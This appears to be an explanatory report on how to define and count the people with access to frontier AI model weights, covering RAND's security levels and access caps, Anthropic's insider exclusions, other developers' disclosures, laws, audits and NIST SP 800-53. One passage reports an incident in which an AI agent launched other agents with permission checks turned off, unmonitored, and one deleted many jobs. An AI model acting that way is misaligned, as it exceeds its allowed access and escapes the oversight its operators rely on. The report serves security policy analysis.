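# How security standards define privileged users, and which definitions could count access to frontier AI model weights

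## Why a count of people with weight access needs a definition

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training. A language model's architecture is a fixed sequence of calculations, and the weights determine what those calculations produce from a given input. Developers store the weights as files, which take up terabytes for the leading models, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American policy research organization RAND. Anyone with the files, the architecture and enough computing power can run the model.

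Model weights cost far more to produce than to use. RAND cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, models that have long since been superseded. Running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The architecture is a smaller obstacle to a thief, who might infer it from the weights.

Someone who steals the weights also escapes most of the developer's safeguards. A developer that keeps its weights private can monitor customers' requests, close accounts and train the model to refuse dangerous requests. A thief can run the copy on other machines, where the developer can't see or stop its use, and retrain it until it stops refusing. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, adds that the thief could then share the retrained model with everyone else.

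A stolen model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after a better one comes out. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, made this point in a podcast interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. He thought the argument that stolen models soon become outdated had some force where countries compete to have the best model, but much less where the worry is misuse.

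According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, nobody had publicly confirmed such a theft as of December 2025. RAND, however, counts one leading model, arguably two, that leaked permanently.

Model weights can leak through staff. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists employees and contractors with privileged access among the threats. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) explains that insiders already hold working credentials, so they don't need to break in. It gives the example of a Google employee whom the US Department of Justice charged with stealing AI trade secrets to start a company in China. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about a good deal, but they agreed that insiders are a serious risk.

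Nevo used a calculation to show why the number of insiders matters. Suppose a chief executive is 98 percent sure that each of 50 employees won't leak the weights. If the employees' temptations are independent, the chance that none of them leaks is 0.98^50, or about 36 percent, which leaves a 64 percent chance of a leak. The calculation is crude, as Nevo said, and it ignores the chance of catching someone in the act, but the result depends heavily on the headcount. On the same assumptions, 20 employees give a 33 percent chance of a leak and 200 give a 98 percent chance.

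The number of people with access to a model's weights depends on what counts as access. Nevo said that hundreds of people had access even at the most careful companies. A few minutes later he said that in some sense everyone has access, since anyone can ask a chatbot a question and the weights produce the answer. Both statements are true, but he used "access" differently in each. Some of RAND's experts wanted to reduce the number to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND itself proposed limits of 100, 50 and 20 people for different kinds of access.

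Outsiders have little information about how well AI companies protect their model weights. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* says it is impossible to tell exactly which of RAND's five security levels each company has reached. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 0 percent on a criterion that called for numerical security thresholds; the developer had promised "strong access controls" but gave no figure. A count of people with access to the weights looks like a good remedy. It is short, it can show change over time, and a company can publish it without revealing details that would help a thief, but the company first has to define who counts as having access.

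### One engineer, two accounts

A hypothetical developer has a single model. Ana, a research engineer, has one account for daily work and another for administering storage, and both give her access to the weights. Three operators work shifts at one round-the-clock post. They share an administrator login that opens everything in storage, though company policy forbids them from accessing the weights. An automated software pipeline uses its own login, called a service account, to copy each new version of the weights to the machines that serve customers. Two programmers maintain the pipeline's code and could change where the copies go.

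An account is a login identity. A role is a bundle of permissions that an administrator attaches to accounts, and a job is a post that somebody holds. The developer could report any of these figures:

| What the developer counts | Number | Who or what is in it |
|---|---|---|
| People whom policy allows to read the weights | 1 | Ana |
| Accounts that belong to one named person | 2 | Ana's two |
| Jobs whose holders can log in to the weights | 2 | Research engineer, operator |
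| Roles that open the weights | 3 | Researcher, storage administrator, pipeline |
| Accounts that open the weights | 4 | Ana's two, the shared login, the service account |
| People who can log in to the weights | 4 | Ana and the three operators |
| People who could get hold of a copy | 6 | Ana, the operators and the two programmers |

The developer could honestly publish either 1 or 6. The number of accounts and the number of people are both four only by coincidence, and a single change can make them differ. If Ana gets a third account, the number of accounts rises, but nobody new can reach the weights. If the operators tell a fourth colleague the shared password, the number of people rises, but the number of accounts stays the same and no system records the change.

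That last case matters because computers keep records by account. Even at its lowest security level, RAND recommends logging which account opened the weights and when, and banning shared accounts. Without that ban, nobody can use the log to list the people who opened the weights.

### Privileged users and people who need to know

Least privilege is the rule that each user or program gets only the access its task needs. RAND's basic version uses a handful of broad, predefined roles, such as engineering or human resources. At the next level up, the security team regularly removes permissions that people no longer use. Need to know is a related rule that lets people see secret material only if their work requires it, however trustworthy they are. A privileged user is, broadly, someone who can do things on a system that ordinary users cannot, such as creating accounts, changing other people's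 permissions or switching off the logs.

Privileged users overlap with the people who can reach the weights, but neither group contains the other. A researcher may read the weights every day from an account with no special privileges. An administrator may lack permission to read them but be able to grant herself that permission in a minute.

Least privilege also does not guarantee a small count. Nevo conceded that companies in some sense need hundreds of people working with the weights, including engineers who build the infrastructure and researchers who study a model's inner workings. A company with 300 such people could fully comply with least privilege and still report 300 people with access.

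### Permission, ability and use

Being permitted to read the weights is one thing, and being able to obtain them is another. A quarrel over Anthropic's security policy gives an idea of the gap. In November 2025 the LessWrong writer Habryka published a post titled *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, about the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had promised in that policy to protect its weights against most attackers but not against "sophisticated" insiders. By these it meant insiders who have, or can request, access "to systems that process model weights". (Anthropic has since rewritten the policy.)

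Copies of Claude's weights also run in data centers owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Habryka and the people he asked had taken "insiders" to mean about 50 to 100 people. He estimated that the group would number 2,000 to 3,000 if the word also covered everyone at the cloud companies who could get to the machines.

These are one critic's guesses, and an Anthropic employee contested the larger one, doubting that thousands of people at the partner companies had authorized access. Habryka answered that the count should cover everyone who could physically or digitally get to the machines, because a thief ignores authorization. The employee thought, though without being sure, that people without authorization would find it hard to extract anything, and noted that a person with authorized access to something may also be unable to extract it. Another participant argued that well-built cloud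 hardware locks out the data center's own staff, but Habryka doubted that it would hold against someone free to open up the machine. Only tests of the hardware could settle that question. The rest of the disagreement is about how to define access, and the choice of definition changed the estimate by a factor of at least twenty.

Counting the people who have actually read the weights is different again, because it concerns the past. Suppose last month's log at Ana's company has entries for her daily account, the shared login and the pipeline. Then Ana and between one and three operators opened the files, which makes two to four people, although six could have obtained a copy. A count taken from the log would understate the risk at a company that grants permissions freely but whose staff seldom use them, because a thief needs to use a permission only once.

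### Comparable and auditable

A count is comparable if two developers whose staff have the same real ability to reach the weights would get the same number. It is auditable if an outsider can reproduce it from records and tests without relying on the developer's word. People who ask for "transparency" tend to want both, but a count can easily have one without the other.

Suppose each developer reports how many people hold the role it calls "weights administrator". An auditor can check that figure against the list in the access system. But one developer might give the role to 8 people while 40 others can reach the weights through general permissions on the computing cluster, and another might give the role to all 48 people with access. An audit would confirm the first developer's count of 8 and the second's count of 48, even though the same number of people can reach the weights at each.

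Each developer could instead report how many people could leave with a full copy, acting alone, within a week. Two honest companies with identical systems should report roughly the same number. But no file contains that number, so their engineers would have to use judgment, and an outsider would have to take their word for it. Break-in tests help if outsiders run them. Nevo thought a government or the public could not rely on a finding that a company is secure if only its own employees had made it.

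An AI company may also not hold all the records needed for a count. Habryka thought it quite unlikely that Anthropic had tamper-proof logs of who physically reached the cloud companies' machines. If he was right, an auditor with every document Anthropic held would still lack some of the information needed to count the people with access.

### Five questions for any definition

Other fields have been deciding for years who can reach something valuable, which makes their rules natural candidates. SP 800-53, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a catalogue of security controls that federal agencies apply to their computer systems. PCI DSS, the payment card industry's data security standard, binds businesses that store, process or transmit card data. Nuclear rules, in the United States and elsewhere, govern which workers may get near material that someone could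 turn into a weapon. None of their authors had model weights in mind, so each definition needs the same examination:

1. Which asset draws the boundary? Weights are easier to fence off than some secrets. A later RAND report observes that a company can centralize them on secured servers, whereas algorithmic insights also live in documents, conversations and people's heads. Even so, researchers may have made copies that nobody tracks. RAND's 2024 study also warns that a compressed copy works decently and that a quarter of some models might be dangerous enough. A count of who can reach the main storage would miss anyone who can reach only those.

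2. Which ability brings someone inside it? Candidates include running the model, reading the weights, copying them, changing who may read them and editing the code that handles them. It also matters whether a person can act alone. If every change to the pipeline needed approval from someone outside the pair who maintain it, Ana's two programmers would drop out of a count of people who could take the weights single-handed.

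3. What unit does the developer count? Accounts, roles, jobs and people gave different totals at a company with six relevant staff, and service accounts have to go somewhere.

4. What record does the developer keep, and for what period? From its third security level up, RAND wants nobody to have standing access, so that permissions lapse and people have to renew them. That is good practice, and it can make a snapshot misleading: a company might truthfully report that nobody had access at midnight on 30 June when 60 people had held it at some point that spring.

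5. Who checks it? The developer's own security team, an assessor whom the developer pays and a government inspector with a right of entry could all sign the same number. They differ in what they may open, whom they may interview and what they lose by getting it wrong.

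## RAND's proposed limits of 100, 50 and 20 people

In a 2024 study, RAND proposed three limits on access to model weights for developers that want to withstand organized criminals and their own staff. At most 100 people should be able to run their own code on the weights through a channel that limits what comes out, at most 50 should work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 should be able to make copies. All three figures appear in one sentence of a long appendix, which gives no calculation for them.

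RAND based its proposed limits of 100, 50 and 20 people on interviews and judgment. The researchers interviewed 32 people (31, according to the report's conclusion). Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, including eight in information security. The rest were six national security officials, six security experts from industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two specialists in insider threats. The researchers also read academic papers, government guidance and accounts of real attacks, and compiled 38 ways of stealing weights. Experts then scored how likely attackers of different strengths were to succeed with each.

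Those scores helped RAND decide the security level at which to require each defense. As a rule, this is the level that corresponds to the weakest attacker with more than a 20 percent chance of succeeding at the attack the defense should stop. The team also adjusted its drafts in rounds of consultation, and RAND warns that not every expert supported every recommendation. The caps are best read as an informed compromise, since nobody showed that access for 100 people is safe but access for 150 is not.

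### Five levels of security

RAND defines five security levels by the attackers that a system at each level can probably stop. It describes those attackers by how many people and how much time and money they have. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) later reprinted these definitions. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Their resources, at most | Who may reach the weights |
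|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Relevant subgroups of employees |
| 2 | Professional hackers after easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Relevant employees, including the full relevant development team |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million; or an insider's existing access | 100, 50 or 20 people, depending on the kind of access |
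| 4 | Leading state hacking groups | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Same caps as Level 3 |
| 5 | The top states' highest-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Same caps, and nobody may work with the weights alone |

Level 2 sets no numeric limit, so a developer with 30 engineers and one with 600 could both comply. The whole relevant development team may have access to anything sensitive, which covers the weights, code that can access them, and any code or configuration file that affects the system's security.

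Level 2 has no cap because it doesn't address threats from insiders. The caps begin at Level 3, which counts employees among the possible attackers. Limiting the number of people with access also helps against outsiders, who may get in by taking over an employee's login or laptop.

### What each cap covers

At Level 3, RAND proposes ending ordinary read access to the weights, because anyone who can open the files can easily copy them. Staff would instead use one of three kinds of interface, though a company's security team could reject some of these or add others.

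One kind consists of functions that the security team has examined and judged hard to abuse, such as one that takes a chatbot question and returns a text answer. Researchers who retrain a model would get two more functions. One runs an input through the model and returns the results of its final layer, and the other carries the training corrections back from that layer to the input. Choosing safe functions takes care, because even a function that returns a single weight would let a user collect them all by calling it repeatedly. RAND would open the retraining functions only to trusted researchers, but it doesn't limit how many researchers can have access.

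The cap of 100 applies to a more flexible arrangement, in which a researcher sends whatever code she likes to a secure server and the server restricts how much data it sends back. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that 100 bits per second might be enough, since people can't take in information faster than that. Researchers would still have to adapt their ordinary work. For example, a chart sent as a picture uses up a lot of the allowance, so the server would send the underlying figures and the researcher's computer would draw the chart.

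Up to 50 people could work on an isolated network, where they can use the weights however they like but can't carry data out. The computers have no outside connections, and guards or other checks keep storage devices from entering or leaving the room. This relies on people being able to take out very little data in memory or on paper, and RAND expects it may become harder to make sure nobody is carrying a digital device. Nevo suggested such rooms for research into a model's inner workings. Some researchers say this research requires reading large parts of the weights freely, but others dispute that.

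The limit of 20 applies to people who can copy the weights, which a company has to do when it opens a new data center, for example. Several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, must approve any copying and set the number of copies in advance.

None of these caps exactly fits a person with plain read access, although RAND acknowledges that many existing ways of working, including popular software for debugging and interpretability research, give users the full weights. The cap of 20 is the closest match, because these users can copy what they read. According to Nevo, hundreds of people had access at even the most careful companies in 2024. If he meant full read access, that figure should be compared with 20, not 100.

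RAND doesn't say whether the three groups overlap, so the combined limit is unclear. If everyone who can make copies also belongs to the other two groups, and everyone on the isolated network also has output-limited access, the total is 100 people. If the groups don't overlap, it is 170.

### The arithmetic of quotas

Limiting output makes theft slow. RAND suggests that everything leaving the secure server in a year should come to less than 1 percent of the size of the weights. For a model of 1 terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes (GB), that is 10 GB. It also suggests giving each approved researcher a quota of 1 GB a month, with a hard limit on the number of accounts that receive one, for example 50. Without the limit on accounts, a company could keep every individual quota small and still let the whole model out. With it, the most that can leave is:

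50 accounts × 1 GB × 12 months = 600 GB a year

If 50 researchers each used a full quota of 1 GB a month, they would take out 600 GB a year. That is 60 percent of a 1,000 GB model and sixty times the suggested yearly maximum of 1 percent, or 10 GB. Even one researcher using her full quota would exceed the maximum, at 12 GB a year. To keep all 50 accounts within it, the company would have to cut each quota to about 17 MB a month.

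Other examples don't fit together either. The cap allows 100 people this kind of access, but only 50 accounts get a quota. With shared accounts banned, half of the 100 would have no quota. If all 100 had one, they could take out 1,200 GB a year, more than the entire model. A server limited to 400 kilobytes an hour, another of the examples, would release about 3.5 GB a year, which is within the 1 percent limit but less than a third of what one researcher's quota allows. The rate is about 890 bits per second, roughly nine times as fast as RAND thinks a person can read.

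These are illustrations, and a developer could choose a consistent set. The choice matters because a compressed or partial copy may be all a thief needs. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth of the full size. With quotas of 1 GB a month, theft would take this long:

| Accounts the thief controls | Full model (1,000 GB) | Useful tenth (100 GB) |
|---|---|---|
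| 1 | 83 years | 8 years |
| 50 | 20 months | 2 months |
| 100 | 10 months | 1 month |

The quota protects well against one disloyal researcher but poorly against a hacker who has taken over the whole group's accounts. Nevo's calculation about 50 trusted employees was based on the number of people, since each additional person might steal the weights. With a quota, the company should count accounts instead, because a hacker with 50 stolen logins has 50 quotas without recruiting anybody.

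Higher levels limit total output, not the number of people. At Level 4, hardware such as low-capacity cables would limit the total output of all continuous connections to perhaps 5 percent of the model a year, a threshold that RAND says needs more research. At Level 5, up to 50 GB a month, or again 600 GB a year, could leave an isolated network, but several people would have to review and approve every removal.

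### The dispute over how many people

The experts disagreed more about how many people should have access than about most other things at this level. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number is in the low tens, while others rejected so large a cut. RAND doesn't identify who took which side, so it is unclear whether the objections came mainly from the companies that would have to make the cut.

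RAND argues that constrained interfaces remove much of the conflict between limiting access and keeping researchers productive. A researcher who can do her job through an approved function doesn't need a copy of the model. Nevo described the same idea to Rodriguez and Harris as three steps: gather all copies into one controlled system, reduce the number of people who can read them in full, and build safer interfaces for everybody else. His impression in 2024 was that AI companies had not fully completed even the first step.

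This reply depends on how well the interfaces work, and the experts disagreed about that too. Some thought output limits were extremely useful and no great burden on legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and severely disruptive. In the interviews, some employees complained about having to rely on pre-approved code, and the more flexible alternative would require building new infrastructure. The interfaces might well settle the dispute at a company where they work, but RAND reports no trial of them at any company.

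Part of the disagreement may come from the word "access". If the stricter experts were thinking of people who could copy the weights, 20 is about what they wanted. If they meant anyone who works with the weights internally, 100 is far too many. RAND describes the dispute as one about authorization to access the weights, which fits either reading.

### Whether the numbers have changed

RAND's June 2024 revision of the study only added acknowledgments, corrected the formatting and extended the appendix on methods of attack. In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published a larger follow-up that applied the same approach to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. They renamed the 2024 levels "weight security levels" and presented their own levels as building on them "rather than replacing" them. A developer that wants to protect its insights must first meet a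 suitable weight level, so the caps of 100, 50 and 20 carry over with the rest of the 2024 framework.

At the follow-up's workshop in May 2025, 20 experts discussed what counts as an insight, who could steal one and which defenses would help. The follow-up did not retest the proposed limits.

### The caps against the five questions

The proposal does well at sorting people by what they can do with the weights. It ignores job titles, so two developers with the same interfaces should put similar staff in the same group. But it doesn't account for power over the controls. It is unclear whether the group of 20 includes an administrator who can add herself to it, or a programmer who maintains the interface. RAND treats editing the interface's code as sensitive and wants at least two people to approve every change, but it sets no limit on how many people may edit or approve. The two pipeline programmers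 at Ana's company could fall outside all three caps.

For a single model, the asset being protected is fairly clear. Level 2 requires the developer to prevent stray copies of the weights or search for them regularly, and Level 3 confines the weights to a few centrally managed locations. But it is unclear whether a limit applies to each model, each network or the whole company. A developer with three isolated networks might admit 50 different people to each and claim to be within the limit of 50, although 150 people would have access in total.

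RAND's limits count people, which is the right unit for judging the risk of betrayal, but RAND doesn't say which people to count. If one employee asks for a copy of the weights, several colleagues and an executive approve it, and an engineer runs the command, the company could count all of them or only the engineer. RAND also doesn't say whether to count managers who can order a subordinate to fetch the weights, or contractors, although Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name contractors alongside employees when they explain why wider access to an insight raises the risk of theft. RAND bars third-party services from the weights, yet it lets developers store them with a cloud provider on a network reserved for sensitive data. It leaves developers to decide whether to count the provider's administrators, who account for most of the difference between Habryka's two estimates for Anthropic.

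From Level 2, the security team should track which individuals, devices, services, roles and processes can reach which resources, and should store its logs where nobody can edit them. This inventory could be used to count people who have access but haven't used it. The caps don't specify a time period, though, so a company could rotate 300 people through 100 places in a year without exceeding the limit on any day.

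Nobody has the job of checking the caps. RAND says its benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from Irregular, the company that co-author Dan Lahav runs, describes them as preliminary. At Level 3, an elite external team tests the defenses by trying to steal the weights, using the system's design, its code and employee credentials. The team would prove the company's count wrong if it succeeded from an account that supposedly had no access, but the count could still be wrong if the team failed, because it might have missed a route.

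RAND's Level 3 also includes the measures in NIST SP 800-171, a US government standard for contractors that hold sensitive government information. Level 4 includes controls comparable to FedRAMP High, the strictest tier of a US government security program for cloud services, but RAND doesn't require FedRAMP certification. It also doesn't require an assessor to reproduce the three headcounts.

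## What developers disclose about weight access and what the law asks

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published statements about how they protect model weights. These statements describe controls, and sometimes the attackers the companies hope to stop, but none of those discussed here says how many people have access to the weights. Anthropic comes closest to defining access, because it names a group of insiders against whom it doesn't claim to protect the weights. The size of that group would be a useful count, but Anthropic's published account of its weight security doesn't give it.

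### The insiders Anthropic leaves out

Anthropic sorts its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In May 2025 it introduced the third level, ASL-3, along with its Claude Opus 4 model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the safeguards aim to make the models harder to use for catastrophic harm and to keep anyone from illicitly obtaining the weights.

That same month, Anthropic narrowed the second aim. Its policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a capable foreign government. On 14 May 2025, it revised a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, a change Anthropic (2026) describes as minor. The size of the change depends on how many people count as "sophisticated", which Anthropic defines by access, although the word suggests skill.

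Anthropic's February 2026 risk report contains two versions of that definition. A footnote on weight security covers insiders who have persistent access to systems that process the weights or who "can request time-limited access" to them. An earlier appendix listing the attackers outside ASL-3's scope mentions sophisticated insiders and those with persistent access, but not those who can request temporary access.

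The difference could be large, because Anthropic published non-binding plans in October 2024 to replace standing, high-privilege access to the weights with temporary access. Suppose Ana's company did the same, and she and the three operators had to request access an hour at a time. The number of people with persistent logins to the weights would fall from four to zero, but all four could still get in by asking. So could anyone else the company allowed to ask, including people who had never needed access.

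"Systems that process model weights" is also a broad phrase, since it includes the cloud companies' machines that run Claude. In the 2025 dispute over Anthropic's policy, an Anthropic employee interpreted the protections as covering theft by partner companies' staff who have physical access to those machines but no authorized access to the weights. Anthropic's later definition, read literally, could mean that the security claim does not cover theft by a technician with persistent access to the machines.

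Anthropic kept the exclusion in its second risk report, published in August 2026. According to a security blogger's review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company said that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet withstand sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was unhappy with this because Anthropic had also disclosed a more capable model that it was keeping for internal use. He thought the theft of that model would be extremely bad.

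Anthropic asks more of the industry as a whole. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that, once AI can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams, even malicious employees "with maximal levels of access" should gain no significant ability to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require controls on everyone up to the chief executive. The policy also recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", RAND's fourth security level, which includes caps on access, but "roughly" would let a developer adopt the level without the caps. Anthropic says it can't commit to these recommendations on its own.

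### Controls without a headcount

In February 2026 Anthropic listed ten notable security controls. A second employee must approve each request for access to the weights. Only approved company devices can log in to systems that contain them, and people with privileged cloud identities must log in again every hour. Network limits slow large transfers, as RAND recommended. The list helps outsiders understand how people get access but not how many have it, since a company could use the same controls for 30 people or 3,000.

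The controls should still leave useful records. Under the 2024 plans, an employee who wants access has to use a hardware key, give a justification and get a colleague's approval. If Anthropic follows these plans and keeps records of the requests, it could list everyone who received access in a given quarter. The list would omit people who could have requested access but didn't, and administrators who could bypass the approval system.

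Anthropic now discloses less about how well the controls work. Its February list marked one redaction, in the item on second approvals. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says the company redacted caveats on six of the ten controls but doesn't identify which six. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the approval rule covers every route to the weights.

The company does publish figures about people when it discusses other risks. In February it reported that, for more than 90 percent of employees, an automated supervisor checked at least a tenth of the code edits and commands that its coding assistant made. In August it disclosed that roughly 50,000 workers at outside vendors had used its models for almost a year without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. This gave the workers no copy of the weights, so it would be wrong to include them in a count of people with weight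 access. But the phrase "people with access to our most capable models" could describe either these workers or people with access to the weights.

A headcount also leaves out software that acts for people. In an incident Anthropic disclosed, an employee gave an open-ended task to an AI agent, a program that acts on its own, on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off. Nobody was monitoring them, and staff noticed only after one had deleted a large number of jobs. Neither commentary on the incident says that the agents could reach model weights. But if an employee with weight access ran agents the same way, a headcount would still include only one person, however many agents used her permissions.

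Anthropic recognizes this problem in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated safety goals (Anthropic, 2026). By 1 January 2027, the company aims to have central records of all its critical AI development and to use AI to search them for worrying behavior by "insiders (both human and AI)". These records would be a much better basis for a count than a list of job titles.

The roadmap is also relevant to whether RAND's isolated networks are practical. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that they were feasible within a year or two. By 19 October it had built prototype environments and was running work in them to measure how much they reduced productivity, although it hadn't concentrated on the physical security that a real isolated network needs. It said it planned to move systems that run its models into isolated environments soon. The roadmap gives no productivity measurements, so it doesn't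 settle the dispute among RAND's experts over how much these restrictions would slow researchers down.

### What the other developers say

OpenAI says less about insiders. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes protecting the model's checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) with encryption and "enhanced access controls". In the section on internal use, OpenAI doesn't explain who can decrypt a checkpoint or what access controls it used before the enhancements.

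OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days earlier, describes isolated training systems, network controls and wider monitoring. It often mentions access, but only customers' access to the model's hacking abilities, which OpenAI limited at first to a small group of testers. It doesn't discuss which employees can reach the weights. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stronger protection of weights among the new security requirements, but it doesn't say how many people have access to them either. An outsider couldn't use these statements to compare OpenAI's exposure to insiders with Anthropic's, though the extra security may be excellent.

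The remaining three companies' frameworks from 2025 also don't specify how many people may have access. Google DeepMind used RAND's levels to recommend security for its models. Meta came closest of the five companies to setting a cap. It promised to restrict its riskiest models to a small number of experts, and models one step below that to a core research team, but it didn't say how many experts it considered a small number or whether it would count the administrators of the machines. xAI said that its security should stop a motivated thief who isn't working for a state, but it didn't say who has access.

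### What the law asks for

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI all cover the risks of a developer's internal use of its own models. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide to complying with them, all three require developers to plan how they will manage those risks and to report on their safeguards and the risks that remain. A company can describe its safeguards without disclosing how many people have access to its model weights, as Anthropic does in its list of ten controls.

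The European code comes closest to having companies count the people with access to weights. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its security appendix, signatories should authorize only the people and software that need access to the weights of unreleased models, audit those authorizations at least every six months, and limit how many people can reach the weights through interfaces without special protection against theft.

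RAND makes a similar distinction between full access and constrained interfaces, but the European code has no equivalent of RAND's figures. The appendix doesn't require companies to report the limits they choose or the number of people with access, although an audit of authorizations should identify most of those people. Requiring the total would be a small step, provided that regulators also specified which interfaces count as protected. Otherwise a company could lower its total by declaring an interface protected.

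California requires its largest frontier developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized changes or transfers by "internal or external parties". Developers must therefore address insider threats, but they don't have to disclose how many people can access the weights. They may also redact material to protect their security, so a count in the full framework could be missing from the public version.

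According to the compliance guide, New York's duties on internal use likewise concern plans and reports on safeguards. Illinois's SB 315, which thezvi lists among the bills Anthropic supported, adds a duty to undergo an audit. Whether an audit produces a count of the people with access depends on what the auditor has to check. An auditor who compares a company's conduct with its own promises can confirm that a second employee approves each request, but has no headcount to confirm unless the company promised one.

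Anthropic's proposals for future legislation would require developers to report thefts. Its Advanced AI Framework of June 2026 includes the unauthorized removal of a model's weights in its definition of a critical safety incident (Anthropic, 2026). These reports would give governments a record of known thefts, but the record would not show whether 20 or 2,000 people at a company could take the weights.

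### Regulators and auditors as readers

In their compliance guide, Sambhav Maheshwari, Joe O'Brien, Theo Bearman and Oliver Guest say developers should write a risk report whenever they put a substantially more capable or riskier model to internal use. Anthropic's staff had its Mythos Preview model for at least six weeks before the company announced it, so a count of people with access to the weights, published at launch, would have missed that entire period.

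The guide proposes indicators for two threats, one of which is insiders. The indicators are meant mainly for confidential submission to regulators, with less in the public summary. A count of people with access to model weights would fit in the confidential submission, and regulators could ask follow-up questions that a company wouldn't want to answer in public, such as which cloud providers' administrators it had included.

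Other researchers group disclosures about internally used models into capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. They suggest that developers could publish some of this information and give some to regulators in private periodic reports. Neither kind of disclosure makes the numbers comparable by itself, since developers could still count different things.

Auditors could at least find out what each number means. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors examine confidential information, check developers' security claims and publish their conclusions. It includes model theft among the risks to audit. It also says auditors should be free to choose their own measurements, so an auditor could count the people with weight access even if the developer preferred to report something else.

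Readers could trust the count more if the audit were deeper. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels. Auditors rely more heavily on what the company tells them at the lower levels, and can rule out significant deception at the highest.

| Assurance level | Status in January 2026 | What it could mean for a weight-access count |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best current practice, recommended as a baseline | The auditor checks a list, but relies heavily on the company to supply it |
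| AAL-2 | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers | The auditor sees more confidential records and looks for routes missing from the list |
| AAL-3 | Not yet feasible | The auditor takes still less on trust |
| AAL-4 | Not yet feasible | The auditor can rule out a materially false count |

The right-hand column applies their general scheme to a headcount. On that reading, no available audit could produce a fully auditable count. That may be too pessimistic, because counting the people who can reach one model's weights is a much narrower task than judging an entire company. An auditor allowed to access the permission system directly and test it might be able to produce such a count well before AAL-4 audits of whole companies are possible.

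A correct count can also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state the conditions under which they hold and to lapse when those conditions change. A new data center or a change in the approval software could be enough to make a count of people with weight access lapse. An annual certificate with a count of 43 people would be of little use if the company moved the weights to another cloud provider a week later.

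Anthropic has promised a policy proposal by 15 December 2026 on evaluators who work inside AI companies, including what access they need and who pays them. These evaluators could follow changes as they happen, but any who needed access to the weights would add to the number of people who have it.

### Whether to publish the number

The main argument for keeping the count confidential is that publishing it could help a thief choose a target. By Nevo's reasoning, each additional person with access makes a leak more likely, so someone who wanted to bribe an insider would prefer the company with the higher count. Counts that are easier to compare across companies would also be more useful to a thief.

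Disclosing a very small number carries a different risk. If a company announced that eight people could copy its weights, an attacker might guess several of them from their public job histories, then threaten them or try to take over their accounts. A breakdown by role or office would make identifying them easier. Anthropic redacts parts of its roadmap partly for a similar reason, to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections.

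Still, the number of people with access reveals little by itself. It doesn't identify anyone or show how to get a terabyte of data past a network limit. A state's intelligence service can probably make its own estimate, and Nevo has already given a rough one in public. Anthropic has said publicly that its ASL-3 protections don't cover sophisticated insiders, which seems more useful to a thief than knowing whether 60 or 90 people have access.

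Secrecy can also hide changes in definitions from the public. Critics could object to the wider exclusion in the May 2025 footnote because Anthropic had published both the footnote and a record of the change. If the company had sent its definition of an insider only to a regulator, nobody else could have seen the group grow. Similarly, a company could halve a confidential headcount by no longer counting contractors, and the public would hear only that access had fallen.

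The definition should therefore be public even if the exact number is not. An attacker would learn very little from knowing who counts as having access, and readers need the definition to make sense of any figure. A developer could give the exact count to an auditor or regulator and publish a range. With RAND's caps as the boundaries, the ranges could be up to 20 people, 21 to 50, 51 to 100, and more than 100. Readers would see a rise from 90 to 110 but not one from 60 to 90. The top range would need dividing further, since it would otherwise cover both a company with 110 people with access and one with 3,000.

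This only works if every developer uses the same definition. The US standards agency NIST is preparing overlays, which are sets of its security controls adapted for AI developers. The overlays could provide a shared definition if they specified whom to count.

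## NIST SP 800-53: privileged roles that each organization defines

The current edition of the SP 800-53 catalogue is NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). A revised release in August 2025 dealt mostly with software development and updates and did not change the rules on privileged users. The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5*, a vendor's guide, counts 1,014 entries in that release, sorted into 20 families such as access control and personnel security.

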